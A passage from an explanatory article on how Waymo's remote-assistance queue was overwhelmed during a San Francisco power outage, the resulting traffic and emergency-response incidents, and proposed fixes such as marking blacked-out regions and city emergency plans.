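A rough calculation shows how a system can cope for hours and then fail. If each vehicle normally asks for help once an hour and an agent needs 20 seconds to reply, 3,000 vehicles keep about 17 of the 70 agents busy. If 800 of those vehicles start asking every four minutes because of dark traffic lights, requests arrive at 237 a minute. The agents can answer only 210, so the line grows. With 400 vehicles in the dark area, there would be only 143 requests a minute and hardly any wait. These rates are invented, but the result is consistent with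 Waymo's remark that the checks had worked well in smaller outages.

The delays also affected people who were not Waymo passengers. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. A stopped Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one employee was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. The agency concedes that the effects of the vehicles are hard to separate from those of the outage, and that its records undercount the incidents.

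A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some of the stranded taxis were blocking others. An agent who handles each vehicle separately may clear one to move while another is blocking it. Chen and colleagues propose first serving the requests with the largest benefit per second of response time, but their driving tests involve one car at a time. Ranking would also have helped little that evening if hundreds of vehicles had sent much the same request.

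When a shared cause makes many vehicles uncertain, one answer can serve them all. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives every vehicle there the context and reduces the number of requests for help. A sudden rise in questions about dark traffic lights also sets off an internal alert. San Francisco wants regulators to go further and require operators to have emergency plans, test them with the city, and update them as their fleets grow.
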